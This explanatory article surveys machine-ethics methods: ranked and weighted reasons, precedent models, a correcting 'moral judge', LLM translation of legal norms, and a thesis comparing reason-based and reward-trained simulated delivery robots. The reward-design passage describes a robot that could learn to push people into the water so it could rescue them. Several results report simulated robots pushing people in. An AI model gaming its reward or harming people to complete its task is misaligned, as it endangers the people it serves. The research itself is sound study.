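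Graff proves that the network can reproduce the basic conclusions of any extension of Horty's system, as long as the rules are finite in number, have simple premises and conclusions, and contain no loops. But each set of numbers yields exactly one extension, so a theory with two extensions needs two sets. A designer who picks one set has settled the dilemma, perhaps without noticing.

The ban on loops matters in the bridge case because, if the robot can't both wait and rescue, each option counts against the other and creates a loop. Graff leaves such loops to future work. An engineer can avoid the loop by treating both duties as reasons for or against entering the bridge, as in defeasible deontic logic.

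### Learning the numbers

Somebody still has to choose the values. Graff's thesis sketches a way to learn them by *gradient descent*, the method used to train neural networks. People judge what the agent should do in a set of cases, and a program repeatedly adjusts each value to bring the network's output closer to their judgements.

For example, let p = 5 be the weight of the promise and s = 2 the weight of each sleeper, and suppose people think the robot should cross even with three people asleep. The output is p − 3s = −1, and we can set the target at +1. The squared error is (−1 − 1)² = 4. Its slope is −4 with respect to p and 12 with respect to s, so the program should raise p and lower s. If it subtracts a twentieth of the corresponding slope from each weight, p becomes 5.2 and s becomes 1.4. The output is then 5.2 − 4.2 = 1, which matches the target. Real training would use smaller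 steps and many cases, some requiring conflicting changes to the weights.

In 2023 Graff still called this an "uncertain aspiration", partly because of the functions that turn totals into 0 or 1. Their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the program can't use it to find which way to move. A common remedy in machine learning is to replace the jump with a steep but smooth curve.

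Another difficulty is that people's verdicts only narrow the numbers to a range. If people say that the robot should cross with two sleepers but not with three, p could be anywhere between 2s and 3s. Two networks could give the same verdict in every training case but different verdicts in a new case, such as one where a swan is nesting under the bridge.

### Estimating weights by search

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) represents a decision as a graph of the reasons for and against each option and the facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel those reasons. An option's score is the total weight of the reasons for it minus the total weight of the reasons against it. An option is permissible if no other option scores higher.

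In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it, while your hungry niece watches. The promise and your own pleasure each count 2 in favour of eating the cake. Your niece's hunger (3) and pleasure (2) favour giving it to her, but she stole a toy this morning, which counts 3 against doing so. Eating the cake wins by 4 to 2. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which cancels that reason, and it turns out that your niece regrets the theft, which lowers its weight from 3 to 1. Giving her the cake now wins by 4 to 2.

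To find the weights, Alcaraz and colleagues use a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection and random change. It starts with ten lists of weights, all set to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and scores each list by the number of training cases it gets right. It is more likely to keep high-scoring lists, swaps parts between some of them, and changes one weight in a list at random. After 100 rounds, the best list is the estimate.

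To test the algorithm on artificial data, the researchers generated a large random graph with known weights, drew 500 smaller cases from it and computed the correct verdict in each. They gave the algorithm 200 of these cases, without the weights, and used it to predict the verdicts in the other 300. With 50 reasons and modifying facts in the large graph, about 90% of the predictions were right, and with 100, accuracy stayed well above 80%.

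They also checked how well an agent would do if it knew the structure of each case but gave everything the same weight. The comparison covers four ways for modifying facts to change a reason's weight:

| How modifying facts change a weight | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add or subtract | 62.0% | 90.3% |
| Multiply or divide | 69.1% | 92.1% |
| Multiply by the ratio of strengthening to weakening facts | 72.6% | 94.7% |
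| Multiply or divide according to the difference between them | 72.5% | 94.6% |

Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that the weights matter less than one might have thought, and put their contribution at 30 to 40 percentage points. Their own figures give 22 to 28. Even that smaller gain removes 74% to 81% of the mistakes, since the share of wrong verdicts falls from 27–38% to 5–10%. Without the weights, an agent that knows which facts count for what still gets most verdicts right, but an agent that wrongs somebody in three cases out of ten is not usable.

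Noise in the training data made almost no difference. When the researchers gave each training case a 40% chance of having its answer replaced by a random one, accuracy on new cases was still between 90.6% and 94.7%. Random errors don't favour any particular set of weights, so the correct weights still fit best. But human errors are often biased in one direction. If everyone who labels the cases cares too little about people on houseboats, the algorithm will learn to give those people's interests too little weight. The researchers also produced the artificial verdicts by adding up weights, so the tests can't show whether real moral verdicts work like that.

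### When reasons don't add up

There are good grounds to think that several weak reasons often don't outweigh a strong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers universally reject the view that reasons always combine by addition. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain cools you down. That shooting someone would cause pain and that it would cause severe pain are both reasons not to shoot, but adding them would count the same pain twice.

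Reasons that separately support a conclusion can even support the opposite one when they occur together. Nair and Horty describe two symptoms, each of which suggests a disease that a certain drug treats. Together, the symptoms suggest a third disease, for which the drug is inappropriate. Adding up the two reasons would strengthen the case for the drug, even though the doctor shouldn't prescribe it.

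*A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker 2022) defends weighing against such objections. As the encyclopedia presents Tucker's view, reasons add up if they don't overlap, they are *fundamental* (they don't derive their force from other reasons), and whatever modifies them is held fixed. The principle applies only to fully specified options. Heat and rain aren't fundamental, since they count against running only because they make it miserable. The fundamental reason is the misery, which should be counted only once.

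This is a plausible defence of addition, but it leaves engineers with a lot of work, because sensors detect heat and rain rather than misery. One option is to compute the fundamental quantity first. Graff suggests that a separate neural network could estimate the extent of a harm and feed the result into the moral network as a single value. Another option is to reduce the weight of each fact when the other is present. If heat alone counts 4 and rain alone counts 3, but each counts only 1 when they occur together, the total on a hot, wet day is 2.

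A ranked system never adds reasons together, so it can't double-count, and two rules about the same pain have no more effect than one. It also handles the symptoms easily, by ranking a rule that both together count against the drug above the rules for each symptom. Pollock rejected accrual and gave a conclusion only the strength of its strongest argument. That makes sense for a robot whose two cameras both report a swimmer, since there may be only one person in the water. Graff leaves open whether Pollock is right about belief but holds that moral reasons often aggregate, since two people in the water are worse than one.

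### Reasons that change with context

Adding up the weights of reasons is also harder to defend if those weights aren't fixed. *Atomism* is the view that a feature that counts for an action in one situation counts for it with the same force in every other. *Holism*, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy did most to popularise, denies this. Context can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason, as with the coerced promise, and Dancy thinks it can also reverse one. For example, the fact that someone would enjoy an activity is usually a reason to help them do it, but if they would enjoy humiliating people, that is a reason not to help. Some holists, including Cullity, deny that this is a genuine reversal.

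According to the encyclopedia, perhaps the most widely endorsed argument for holism appeals to special relationships. Suppose you can save either Christy or both Amelia and Bedelia. If Christy is your child, you may save her. Holists say this is because your relationship amplifies the reason to save her.

Weighted systems can let several weak reasons outweigh a strong one, because they give each reason a default weight, let other facts modify it, and add up the results. If each life has a weight of 10 and being Christy's parent multiplies hers by 2.5, she outweighs two strangers (25 to 20) but not three (25 to 30). In Horty's system, parenthood can rank the rule for saving Christy above the rules for saving Amelia and Bedelia, but then it defeats any number of such rules, and you ought to save her even if a thousand other children die as a result. The ranking also needs a separate comparison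 for each rival reason, including ones nobody has foreseen, whereas a single multiplier strengthens the reason against all of them.

Reversal, where a reason for an action becomes a reason against it, is more awkward to represent with numerical weights. In the model by Alcaraz and colleagues, a reason's weight can fall to zero but not below. To make enjoyment count against helping, the designer has to cancel it as a reason for helping and add a new reason against. A ranked system does the same with an exclusion and an extra rule.

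Neither approach has an answer to *particularism*, the view that reasons depend on context in so many ways that no finite set of principles could capture them. Dancy argues that holism leads to particularism, but critics point out that one can accept the examples and still think the exceptions follow a manageable pattern. It is at least reasonable to hope for such a pattern when a robot only delivers parcels across a bridge.

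### Small harms and near-absolute prohibitions

Weights work better than rankings for constraints on noise, delay, inconvenience and other harms that are minor individually but serious when they add up. Weights also let a reason vary by degree, so that a louder beep counts for more, whereas a ranked system needs a separate rule for every level of noise.

They are worse at prohibitions that minor considerations should never outweigh. If pushing someone off the bridge counts 1,000 and each late parcel counts 1, a robot with 1,001 late parcels ought to push. One remedy is to give the prohibition more weight than the combined weight of everything that could oppose it, which is possible if the robot can carry only 200 parcels. It isn't possible with the search procedure of Alcaraz and colleagues as they ran it, because no default weight can exceed 5. Three reasons of weight 2 are then enough to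 defeat the prohibition, unless something amplifies it.

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) notes that a principle which silences others may need an infinite weight. No number of parcels can then outweigh the prohibition, but the weights can't settle a conflict between two such principles. If the robot must never push anyone and must never let anyone drown, the total for entering the bridge is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. A ranking gives the same protection without this problem, and it can put either principle first.

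Most people's prohibitions are not quite absolute, however. In the encyclopedia's example, killing one innocent person is presumably wrong if it saves two strangers but permissible if it saves a billion. A weighted system handles this naturally by giving the right to life more weight than saving two lives but less than saving a billion. A ranked system needs an extra rule for catastrophes, and someone has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as one.

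Rankings also work better than weights when reasons are hard to compare. Someone torn between a career in philosophy and one in law will usually still be torn if the philosophy job pays an extra $100 a year. If the reasons for each career had equal weight, the extra $100 would decide the choice. A ranking can leave the choice open with or without the extra $100.

Answer set programming already lets an engineer combine the two methods, because it ranks norms by level and adds up penalties only within a level. Norms about drowning and pushing could go on the top level, where two deaths count for more than one, and norms about lost sleep and late parcels on the level below. The robot could then stay off the bridge to avoid waking three people when it only has a parcel to deliver, but it would still cross to reach someone in the water even if that woke three hundred.

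## Where do the rules and priorities come from?

So far, somebody has given the robot its rules and their ranking. Experts can write them, people can supply them one at a time by correcting what the robot does, and language models can translate them from laws and guidelines. Priorities are usually harder to obtain than rules, because people often write down a norm without stating what it outranks.

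### Experts who write the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of legislation a day, and that burnout is a serious concern.

Experts also disagree about what the rules are. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. When they worked independently, they agreed on about half of the terms and 3% of the rules, even when rules with the same meaning but different forms were counted as matching. After they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement on the rules rose to between 26% and 53%. Someone who writes down a robot's moral duties usually has no such text to work from.

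Every encoding is therefore an interpretation. Horner and colleagues point out that only courts can interpret a provision authoritatively, and only if someone has disputed it in court.

### Learning from decided cases

In 2022, Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms the way common-law courts develop them, by deciding one dispute after another. Different people decide particular cases as they come up, and each decision adds some information about which reasons prevail, so nobody has to write a complete set of rules in advance. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) suggests a robot childminder as an application. The idea builds on Horty's argument in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that courts are best thought of as generating a shared ranking of reasons, rather than as creating and modifying rules.

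The formal version is called the *reason model*. It represents a decided case by its facts, each of which favours one side, the outcome, and the court's reason for that outcome. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) illustrates it with an airline that refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The court rules for the airline because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk, even though it is on a leash or in a cage. The next passenger has a dog that is also a risk and on a leash, but it is an assistance animal. The court can't give the leash as its reason to rule for this passenger, since the first case settled that the risk outweighs it. It can rule for the passenger on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, which the crocodile wasn't. Lawyers call this *distinguishing* the earlier case.

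More precisely, let X be the facts of a decided case and R the reason given for the winning side. For any set U of facts favouring the losing side and any set V favouring the winning side,

U < V if and only if U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V.

In words, the stated reason and any stronger reason that includes it outrank every combination of opposing facts present in the case. A new decision is consistent with the earlier ones if adding it never results in both U < V and V < U.

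Because decisions rank sets of facts, they can handle reasons that outweigh another reason only in combination. Suppose a judge decides that the robot should stay off the bridge, despite the promised parcel, because A, B and C are all asleep on their houseboats. This ranks the three sleepers together above the promise and leaves open whether one or two would have been enough. If the judge had cited only A's sleep, that alone would outweigh the promise in later cases. Mullins points out that, in general, a reason that includes more facts constrains later decisions less, because fewer new situations contain all of them.

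A court that finds an earlier reason too broad can reinterpret the earlier decision by treating some fact that the first court never mentioned as essential to the outcome. Mullins shows that if courts can do this without limit, their stated reasons no longer constrain anyone. An earlier decision then binds only if the new situation has every fact that supported the old outcome and no additional fact against it. A robot that could reinterpret its corrections this freely would learn very little from each one.

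### Decisions that already conflict

Once two earlier decisions contradict each other, the test of consistency would permit no new decision, because none can make the collection consistent again. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), Canavotto studies Horty's suggestion to require only that a new decision add no new inconsistency.

Her formal example has the same structure as this one at the bridge:

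- A child is drowning and someone is on the bridge. The first judge sends the robot onto the bridge because someone is drowning.
- An adult is drowning and the person on the bridge can't swim. The second judge keeps the robot off because someone is on the bridge.

The two judges contradict each other about how a drowning person ranks against a person on the bridge. In a third case, a child is drowning and the person on the bridge can't swim. The third judge may not keep the robot off the bridge merely because someone is on it. The first judge ranked a drowning child above that reason, and the second judge didn't contradict this, because the swimmer in that case was an adult. But the third judge may keep the robot off because someone who can't swim is on the bridge, since no earlier judge has ranked that reason below a drowning child.

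Canavotto proves that earlier decisions, however inconsistent, always leave at least one decision permissible and never require both outcomes at once. She also gives a quick way to check a proposed decision. With twenty possible facts on each side, comparing every pair of opposing reasons would take 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) comparisons, while her method needs at most 300 when there are a hundred earlier decisions for each side.

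### The moral judge

Baum and colleagues took inspiration from Canavotto and Horty but use a simpler procedure. After each action, a *moral judge* looks at the state, its morally relevant facts and what the robot did. If the action was permissible, the judge returns nothing. Otherwise the judge returns a pair (φ, X), meaning that the robot should have done φ because of fact X. The robot then makes two changes to its reason theory:

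1. It adds the rule X → φ, unless it already has it.
2. It ranks this rule above every rule in S\*, the proper scenario it had chosen.

The robot starts with no rules at all. It might then learn as follows, where δ₁ is again the rule to wait and δ₂ the rule to rescue:

| Situation | Chosen scenario | What the robot does | Verdict | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person is drowning | Empty | Continues its delivery | (*rescue*, *drowning*) | Adds δ₂ |
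| A person is on the bridge | Empty | Pushes them off | (*wait*, *bridge*) | Adds δ₁ |
| Both, with the swimmer beyond the bridge | {δ₁} | Waits | (*rescue*, *drowning*) | Adds δ₁ < δ₂ |

Baum and colleagues work through the case in the last row. After this correction, {δ₂} is the only proper scenario in the dilemma, so the robot goes to the rescue.

The robot learns only from its mistakes. If it had picked {δ₂} in the last row, the judge would have had nothing to correct, and the robot would have kept choosing at random. After three random choices, there is a one in eight chance that it still hasn't learned the ranking.

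On a real bridge, people would die during these lessons, so training has to take place in simulation. Baum and colleagues plan to automate the judge at first, and the prototype in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* does so with a module that applies fixed rules. These are the rules the robot is supposed to learn. An automated judge can show that the robot is able to acquire a reason theory, but an expert still has to write that theory.

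### Two judges who disagree

Suppose a second judge thinks that waiting matters more than rescuing. The robot has learned δ₁ < δ₂, so at the next dilemma it moves onto the bridge. The second judge objects that it should have waited because someone was there. The chosen scenario was {δ₂}, so the update adds δ₂ < δ₁. Each rule now outranks the other, which Horty's definition of a priority ordering doesn't allow.

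Baum and colleagues recognise that human feedback may be inconsistent but leave the problem to future research. The published algorithm doesn't check for inconsistency. If the robot carried on regardless, each rule would defeat the other in the next dilemma, the only proper scenario would be the empty one, and the shield would remove no actions. The robot could then disregard both people, which both judges would condemn.

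Repeating either verdict wouldn't help. The robot already has both rules, the update has no rules in the robot's chosen scenario to rank them above, and the algorithm never deletes a priority.

An engineer could add a check that rejects any priority that would complete a cycle. The check would have to follow chains of priorities, because three verdicts can form a cycle even if no two of them contradict each other. For example, one judge might rank rescuing above waiting, a second might rank waiting above keeping quiet, and a third might rank keeping quiet above rescuing. Rejecting the latest priority would also favour the judges who spoke earlier.

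### One judge is enough

The same failure can occur with a single judge whose views never change. In Baum and colleagues' example, the judge ranks rescuing above waiting whenever the robot can't do both. Suppose the robot has so far learned only the rescue rule.

| Situation | Chosen scenario | What the robot does | Verdict | Priority added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone is on the bridge, and the robot can reach the swimmer from the bridge or along the shore | {δ₂} | Goes by the bridge and pushes the person off | (*wait*, *bridge*) | δ₂ < δ₁ |
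| Someone is on the bridge, and the robot can reach the swimmer only by crossing it | {δ₁} | Waits | (*rescue*, *drowning*) | δ₁ < δ₂ |

In the first situation, the robot could have fulfilled both duties by going along the shore. The judge objects only to the route and has no view about which duty matters more there. But the update ranks the new rule above every rule in the chosen scenario, even those it doesn't conflict with. A later correct verdict in a real dilemma then completes the cycle. Restricting the robot to consistent feedback, as Baum and colleagues plan to do at first, would not prevent this.

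A better update would rank the new rule above only the chosen rules that conflict with it in that situation. The first verdict would then add δ₁ without any priority, and the second would correctly rank rescuing first.

### Verdicts that reach too far

Even without a cycle, the update can rank rules that no judge has compared. Suppose the robot has a third rule, δ₃, to keep off the shore path when a child is playing there. It faces the original dilemma while a child is on the path, but it can reach the swimmer by the bridge without going near the child. The robot picks {δ₁, δ₃} and stays where it is, and the judge says that it should have carried out the rescue. The update now ranks rescuing above both waiting and keeping off the path, although the rescue didn't require using the path. If the next swimmer can be reached only by the path while a child is playing there, the robot will take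 it even if that means hitting the child.

Ranking the new rule only above conflicting ones solves this too, but the ranking still doesn't record the circumstances of the verdict. Imagine a judge who puts rescuing first unless the swimmer has a life jacket, in which case the robot should wait for the person on the bridge. This view is coherent, but if the judge gives "someone is on the bridge" as the reason for waiting, the two verdicts form a cycle. In the reason model, the judge could cite the person on the bridge and the life jacket together, and the two decisions would be consistent. The judge in Baum and colleagues' system can name only one labelled fact, so an engineer would need to have created a label for that combination beforehand.

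In other cases the update has too little effect. Suppose the robot can reach a swimmer by the bridge or by the shore path, with an adult standing on the bridge and a child on the path. It can combine the rescue with either of its other duties, but not both. It picks {δ₁, δ₃} and stays put, and the judge tells it to rescue the swimmer. Rescuing now ranks above both other rules, and Baum and colleagues expect this ranking to ensure that the robot puts the rescue first in similar situations.

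It doesn't under the definition of defeat they use, because the rescue rules out the two other duties together but not either one separately, and so defeats neither. The scenario {δ₁, δ₃} is still one of three proper scenarios, and the robot stands by a third of the time however often the judge repeats the verdict. Horty's revised definition of defeat solves the problem because it lets the robot substitute the rescue for one of the other duties. The narrower update also has to treat a rule as conflicting if it contributes to a joint conflict like this one.

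### Who may correct the robot?

Dargasz describes the judge as a "designated moral authority", such as a group of the system's stakeholders, but a group needs a procedure for deciding which verdict to use when its members disagree.

*The Jiminy Advisor* considers agents that receive norms from several stakeholders, such as manufacturers, users and regulators. It aims to bring the stakeholders' contributions into agreement, and rejects both majority rule and a fixed order in which, for example, legal considerations always come before the manufacturer's image. Seeking agreement may suit a household assistant whose stakeholders disagree about privacy. At the bridge, a fixed order seems better for matters of life and death, because a delivery company shouldn't be able to bargain with the coastguard over whether to save a swimmer.

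Legal systems use both the date of a decision and the rank of the court to resolve conflicts between precedents, and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) models a principle of this kind. A court's rank also affects what it may do with an earlier decision. *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint* argues that, in the United States, precedents from a higher court constrain judges differently from precedents set at the same level, and that a standard formal model wrongly treats the two alike. By analogy, a company supervisor might be free to revise the company's earlier corrections of the robot but not the coastguard's.

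Date alone would be a poor guide for the robot. If the latest verdict always took priority, whoever complained last would control the ranking, and a customer with a late parcel has a motive to complain that the robot waited.

Horty's method for reasoning about priorities could let the robot take each judge's authority into account. The robot could store each verdict as a default rule whose conclusion is a priority, rather than adding it to the ranking permanently. The coastguard's guidance and the delivery company's manual were rules of this kind in the earlier example. A further rule could rank the coastguard's verdicts above the company's, so that contradictory verdicts would not form a cycle. Even if nobody had ranked the two judges, the robot would still have to wait or rescue. Storing verdicts separately would also let an engineer withdraw all of a judge's corrections if the judge turned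 out to be careless or malicious.

### Translating written norms with language models

Many norms are already written down, and a language model can translate them much faster than a human coder. Horner and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on a part of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code about handling complaints. They divided the text into short passages and asked the models to turn each into rules of defeasible deontic logic. The prompt set out the steps and gave three worked examples.

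They checked the output in two ways. The first was a score based on six questions. One asks whether the rules cover everything in the passage, and if they don't, the passage's score is halved. The other five apply to each rule in turn and ask whether it

- is syntactically valid,
- has the right meaning,
- correctly distinguishes obligations, permissions and prohibitions,
- has appropriate conditions, and
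- uses clear and consistent names.

A rule that fails one question automatically fails the later ones. For example, a rule whose first mistake is in its conditions scores three out of five, or 0.6. The score falls to 0.3 if the passage's rules are incomplete.

The second check compared the models' rules with 52 rules that experts had written for the same passages. Two rules counted as a full match only if their conditions and conclusions had the same meaning. *Precision* is the share of a model's rules that match an expert's, and *recall* is the share of the experts' rules that the model found.

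| Model and method | Rules produced | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, trained further on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

Even the best versions missed 16 of the 52 expert rules. Giving a model all the passages at once made it more precise, but the model often merged points that needed separate rules. Further training helped for one pass through the examples and then made the results worse, a sign that the model was overfitting the small set.

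Some of the models' apparent mistakes came from omissions in the experts' encoding. One passage requires a company to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframe *or* asks for urgent treatment. The experts encoded only the first condition. Some models encoded both, which lowered their precision scores. The low agreement between human coders also suggests that no model could match any one expert perfectly. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

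The models labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly every time in this comparison. Their typical errors were in how the rules fit together. The code forbids a company to close a complaint unless the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One translation included the exceptions but left out the prohibition itself. Another made the absence of every exception a condition of the prohibition, which defeats the purpose of a defeasible rule. The rule could simply have prohibited closing a complaint, since the exceptions have rules of their own.

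The models had more trouble with names. The experts always used one term for a complaint that the company could resolve within fifteen days, but the models invented several, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". A theorem prover treats these as unrelated facts, so a rule about one does not affect a rule about the other. Cross-references failed for the same reason. The models created a term for having complied with another clause, but no rule established it, so the exception that depended on it could never apply. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of terms from earlier passages, the models reused them more often, but frequently in the wrong places.

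The experiment also left out the superiority relation, because few cases in the text needed it. The omission matters even in one of the prompt's own examples, which forbids certain companies from disclosing personal information about a complaint but requires them to disclose it if the industry ombudsman asks. Without a ranking of these two rules, a company that receives such a request has no duty either to disclose the information or to keep it confidential.

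Decided cases could supply the missing priorities. The Vienna research fund WWTF supports a project by Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis that combines automatic translation of large collections of norms with norms derived from simple individual decisions. In the ombudsman example, a single decision that a company should have disclosed the information because the ombudsman had asked for it would be enough to rank the two rules.

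## How do reason-based agents compare with agents trained by reward?

For her 2025 thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz built a working version of the reason-based delivery robot and tested it at the bridge against a robot that learned its moral conduct from rewards alone. In the main test, the reward-trained robot never pushed anyone into the water, while the reason-based robot pushed 44 people into it over 1,000 episodes. Dargasz still prefers the reason-based design, partly because she thinks the other robot learned the wrong lesson from the simulation.

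### The reason-based robot

The main test world is a seven-by-seven grid with one bridge. One person crosses the bridge, while another walks along the southern shore until they reach a dangerous spot and fall in. People in the water drown after fifteen steps, but the robot can't observe how long they have left. An episode is one delivery attempt of at most 100 steps.

The robot has a reasoning unit, which holds its default rules and their ranking, and three neural networks that Dargasz trained separately:

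- The *delivery network* earned a reward of 1 for reaching the destination.
- The *rescue network* earned a reward of 1 when the last person left the water.
- The *bridge guard* learned to predict which moves push somebody off the bridge. The shield blocks any move that the guard scores above 0.8.

The first two networks learned by *deep Q-learning*. Each estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. Each step yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, and the program corrects the estimate accordingly:

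Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. Dargasz set γ to 0.9. A rescue completed on the robot's next move is then worth 1, while one that takes ten moves is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the network learns to favor faster rescues.

Even this simple duty is hard to express as a reward. Rewarding each rescue would probably have taught the robot to push people in so that it could pull them out, so Dargasz gives a reward only when nobody is left in the water. As written, her formula would also give the reward when the last swimmer drowns, because drowned people are removed from the map too, but her results suggest that the program didn't do this.

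After a simulated judge corrected it over 100 episodes, the robot had learned both of the judge's rules and ranked rescuing above waiting. Dargasz then placed the robot in selected states and displayed its reasoning. It waited for a person on the bridge to move, went to rescue a drowning person, and put the rescue first when the two duties conflicted.

The robot's conduct matched the judge's expectations less well than its reasoning did. The judge expected it to stay off an occupied bridge and to rescue people in the order they fell in. But the bridge guard had learned only to avoid collisions, so the robot still moved onto occupied bridges, and the rescue network steered it to whoever was nearest. In one case, the robot pushed somebody into the water on its way to a swimmer and pulled that person out before going on to the swimmer. The judge kept objecting, but further corrections could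 not help because they change only the rules and their ranking, which were already as the judge wanted.

### The reward-trained robot

For comparison, Dargasz used multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a separate reward for each objective after every action. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew and colleagues have argued that separate rewards can produce behavior that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward.

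Most such methods still combine the rewards into one number for training, so somebody has to decide how much weight each gets. Dargasz adopted a method from Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Let R₀ be the reward for the robot's own task, R_N the penalty for breaking a moral requirement, and R_E the reward for praiseworthy acts. The robot trains on

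R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

and an algorithm finds the smallest weight w for which every optimal policy also earns the highest possible moral total. At the bridge, a delivery earns 1, pushing someone in earns −1, and clearing the water of people earns 1.

Suppose the robot is one step from its destination when somebody falls in far behind it. Delivering earns 1 immediately and ends the episode. If the robot turns back, completes the rescue on its tenth move and delivers on its twentieth, it earns 0.9⁹w + 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.39w + 0.14. Turning back therefore earns more only if the weight w is greater than about 2.2.

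For Dargasz's world, the algorithm gave a minimum weight of 0.53 if the robot always starts in the same corner, and 3.56 if it can start anywhere. The higher minimum comes from a state like the one just described. She trained the robot with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the higher minimum, so strictly speaking the guarantee didn't apply.

### Forty-four avoidable pushes

| Result over 1,000 episodes | Reason-based robot | Reward-trained robot |
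| --- | --- | --- |
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People pushed in | 44 | 0 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |

Dargasz reports that the reason-based robot performed significantly fewer rescues than the reward-trained robot, but neither robot failed to rescue someone when needed. The reward-trained robot had learned where the person on the southern shore would fall in, and it waited there before delivering its package. The reason-based robot often delivered its package, which ended the episode, before anybody fell in.

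The reason-based robot detected a conflict between its duties in 44 episodes, the same as the number of pushes. It was following the judge's ranking, but the pushes were unnecessary because swimmers survived for fifteen steps, which left time for the person on the bridge to move on. The reward-trained robot had learned to wait. If the judge had ranked waiting first, the reason-based robot would probably have scored just as well, so the 44 pushes are mainly a result of the ranking. But under a fixed ranking the robot must either always rush or always wait, whereas the reward-trained robot could learn when waiting was safe.

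Dargasz replies that the reward-trained robot had in effect learned the drowning time, which is specific to this simulation. In the real world, a robot that relies on having fifteen steps might let someone drown. She considers this *overfitting*, learning features of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. By assumption, the simulated judge had no information about how long swimmers had, so the ranking it taught couldn't depend on the drowning time.

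This is a fair criticism of a robot trained in a single world, but Dargasz acknowledges that training in worlds with different drowning times might prevent the problem. Anticipating an accident is also not always a mistake, since it makes sense to have a rescuer nearby if people keep falling in at the same place.

### When the outcome is uncertain

Next, Dargasz made the consequences random. A collision now pushed the person into the water half of the time, and anyone in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step. She started the reason-based robot in the dilemma 1,000 times for each setting, without retraining it.

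| Chance of drowning per step | People pushed in | Rescues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

According to the thesis's main text, only the randomness was new in these tests, but the appendix lists a larger map with three bridges.

The robot put the rescue first every time. Dargasz counts this as *moral robustness*, which requires that an agent's behaviour change significantly only when its circumstances change in a morally significant way. A reward-trained robot might start waiting when the chance of drowning goes from 10% to 11%, a difference that hardly seems to matter. However, a robot that maximises expected reward switches only where the two options are about equally good by its own standard, so a sudden switch does little harm unless that standard is wrong.

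The figures also allow an estimate of whether rushing was worthwhile. Suppose the bridge clears if the robot waits one step. At a 10% chance of drowning, waiting multiplies the swimmer's chance of survival by 0.9. Rescues would fall from 761 to about 685, but the robot would avoid 456 pushes, so rushing is better only if one extra rescue is worth more than six pushes. At a 30% chance of drowning, an extra rescue would have to be worth more than about three and a half pushes. A push doesn't necessarily kill, since the robot can pull the person out again. Somebody might therefore accept these trade-offs, but the robot didn't weigh rescues against pushes.

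Dargasz argues that rescuing fewer people doesn't show worse moral performance, because the reason to put the rescue first is the same in every setting. This argument makes it too easy to defend a bad ranking. If rushing often pushes one person in without saving the other, that is evidence against always rushing. Dargasz partly accepts this, saying that such results could lead a judge to reconsider the ranking.

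This test did not include a reward-trained robot. The algorithm that sets the weight doesn't work in random worlds, because it requires each action to have only one possible result in a given state. Other multi-objective methods could have provided a comparison, but Dargasz leaves this to future work.

### Changing the world after training

The modular design should help when the world changes, because an engineer can replace one network and keep the rest. Dargasz tested this in two worlds, each with two bridges. In the first, she moved the dangerous spot from the southern shore to one of the bridges. In the second, nobody fell in by accident, but a person always stood on the left bridge in the original version and on the right bridge in the altered one.

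| Change and robot | Packages delivered | People pushed in | Rescues / episodes with someone in the water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Dangerous spot moved** | | | |
| Reason-based, no retraining | 1,000 | 0 | 99 / 396 |
| Reason-based, new rescue network | 1,000 | 0 | 417 / 396 |
| Reward-trained, no retraining | 1,000 | 7 | 61 / 791 |
| Reward-trained, new weight and retrained | 1,000 | 0 | 817 / 817 |
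| **Standing person moved** | | | |
| Reason-based, no retraining | 1,000 | 438 | Not reported |
| Reason-based, new bridge guard | 586 | 0 | Not reported |
| Reason-based, new guard and delivery network | 1,000 | 0 | Not reported |
| Reward-trained, no retraining | 477 | 195 | Not reported |
| Reward-trained, new weight and retrained | 1,000 | 0 | Not reported |

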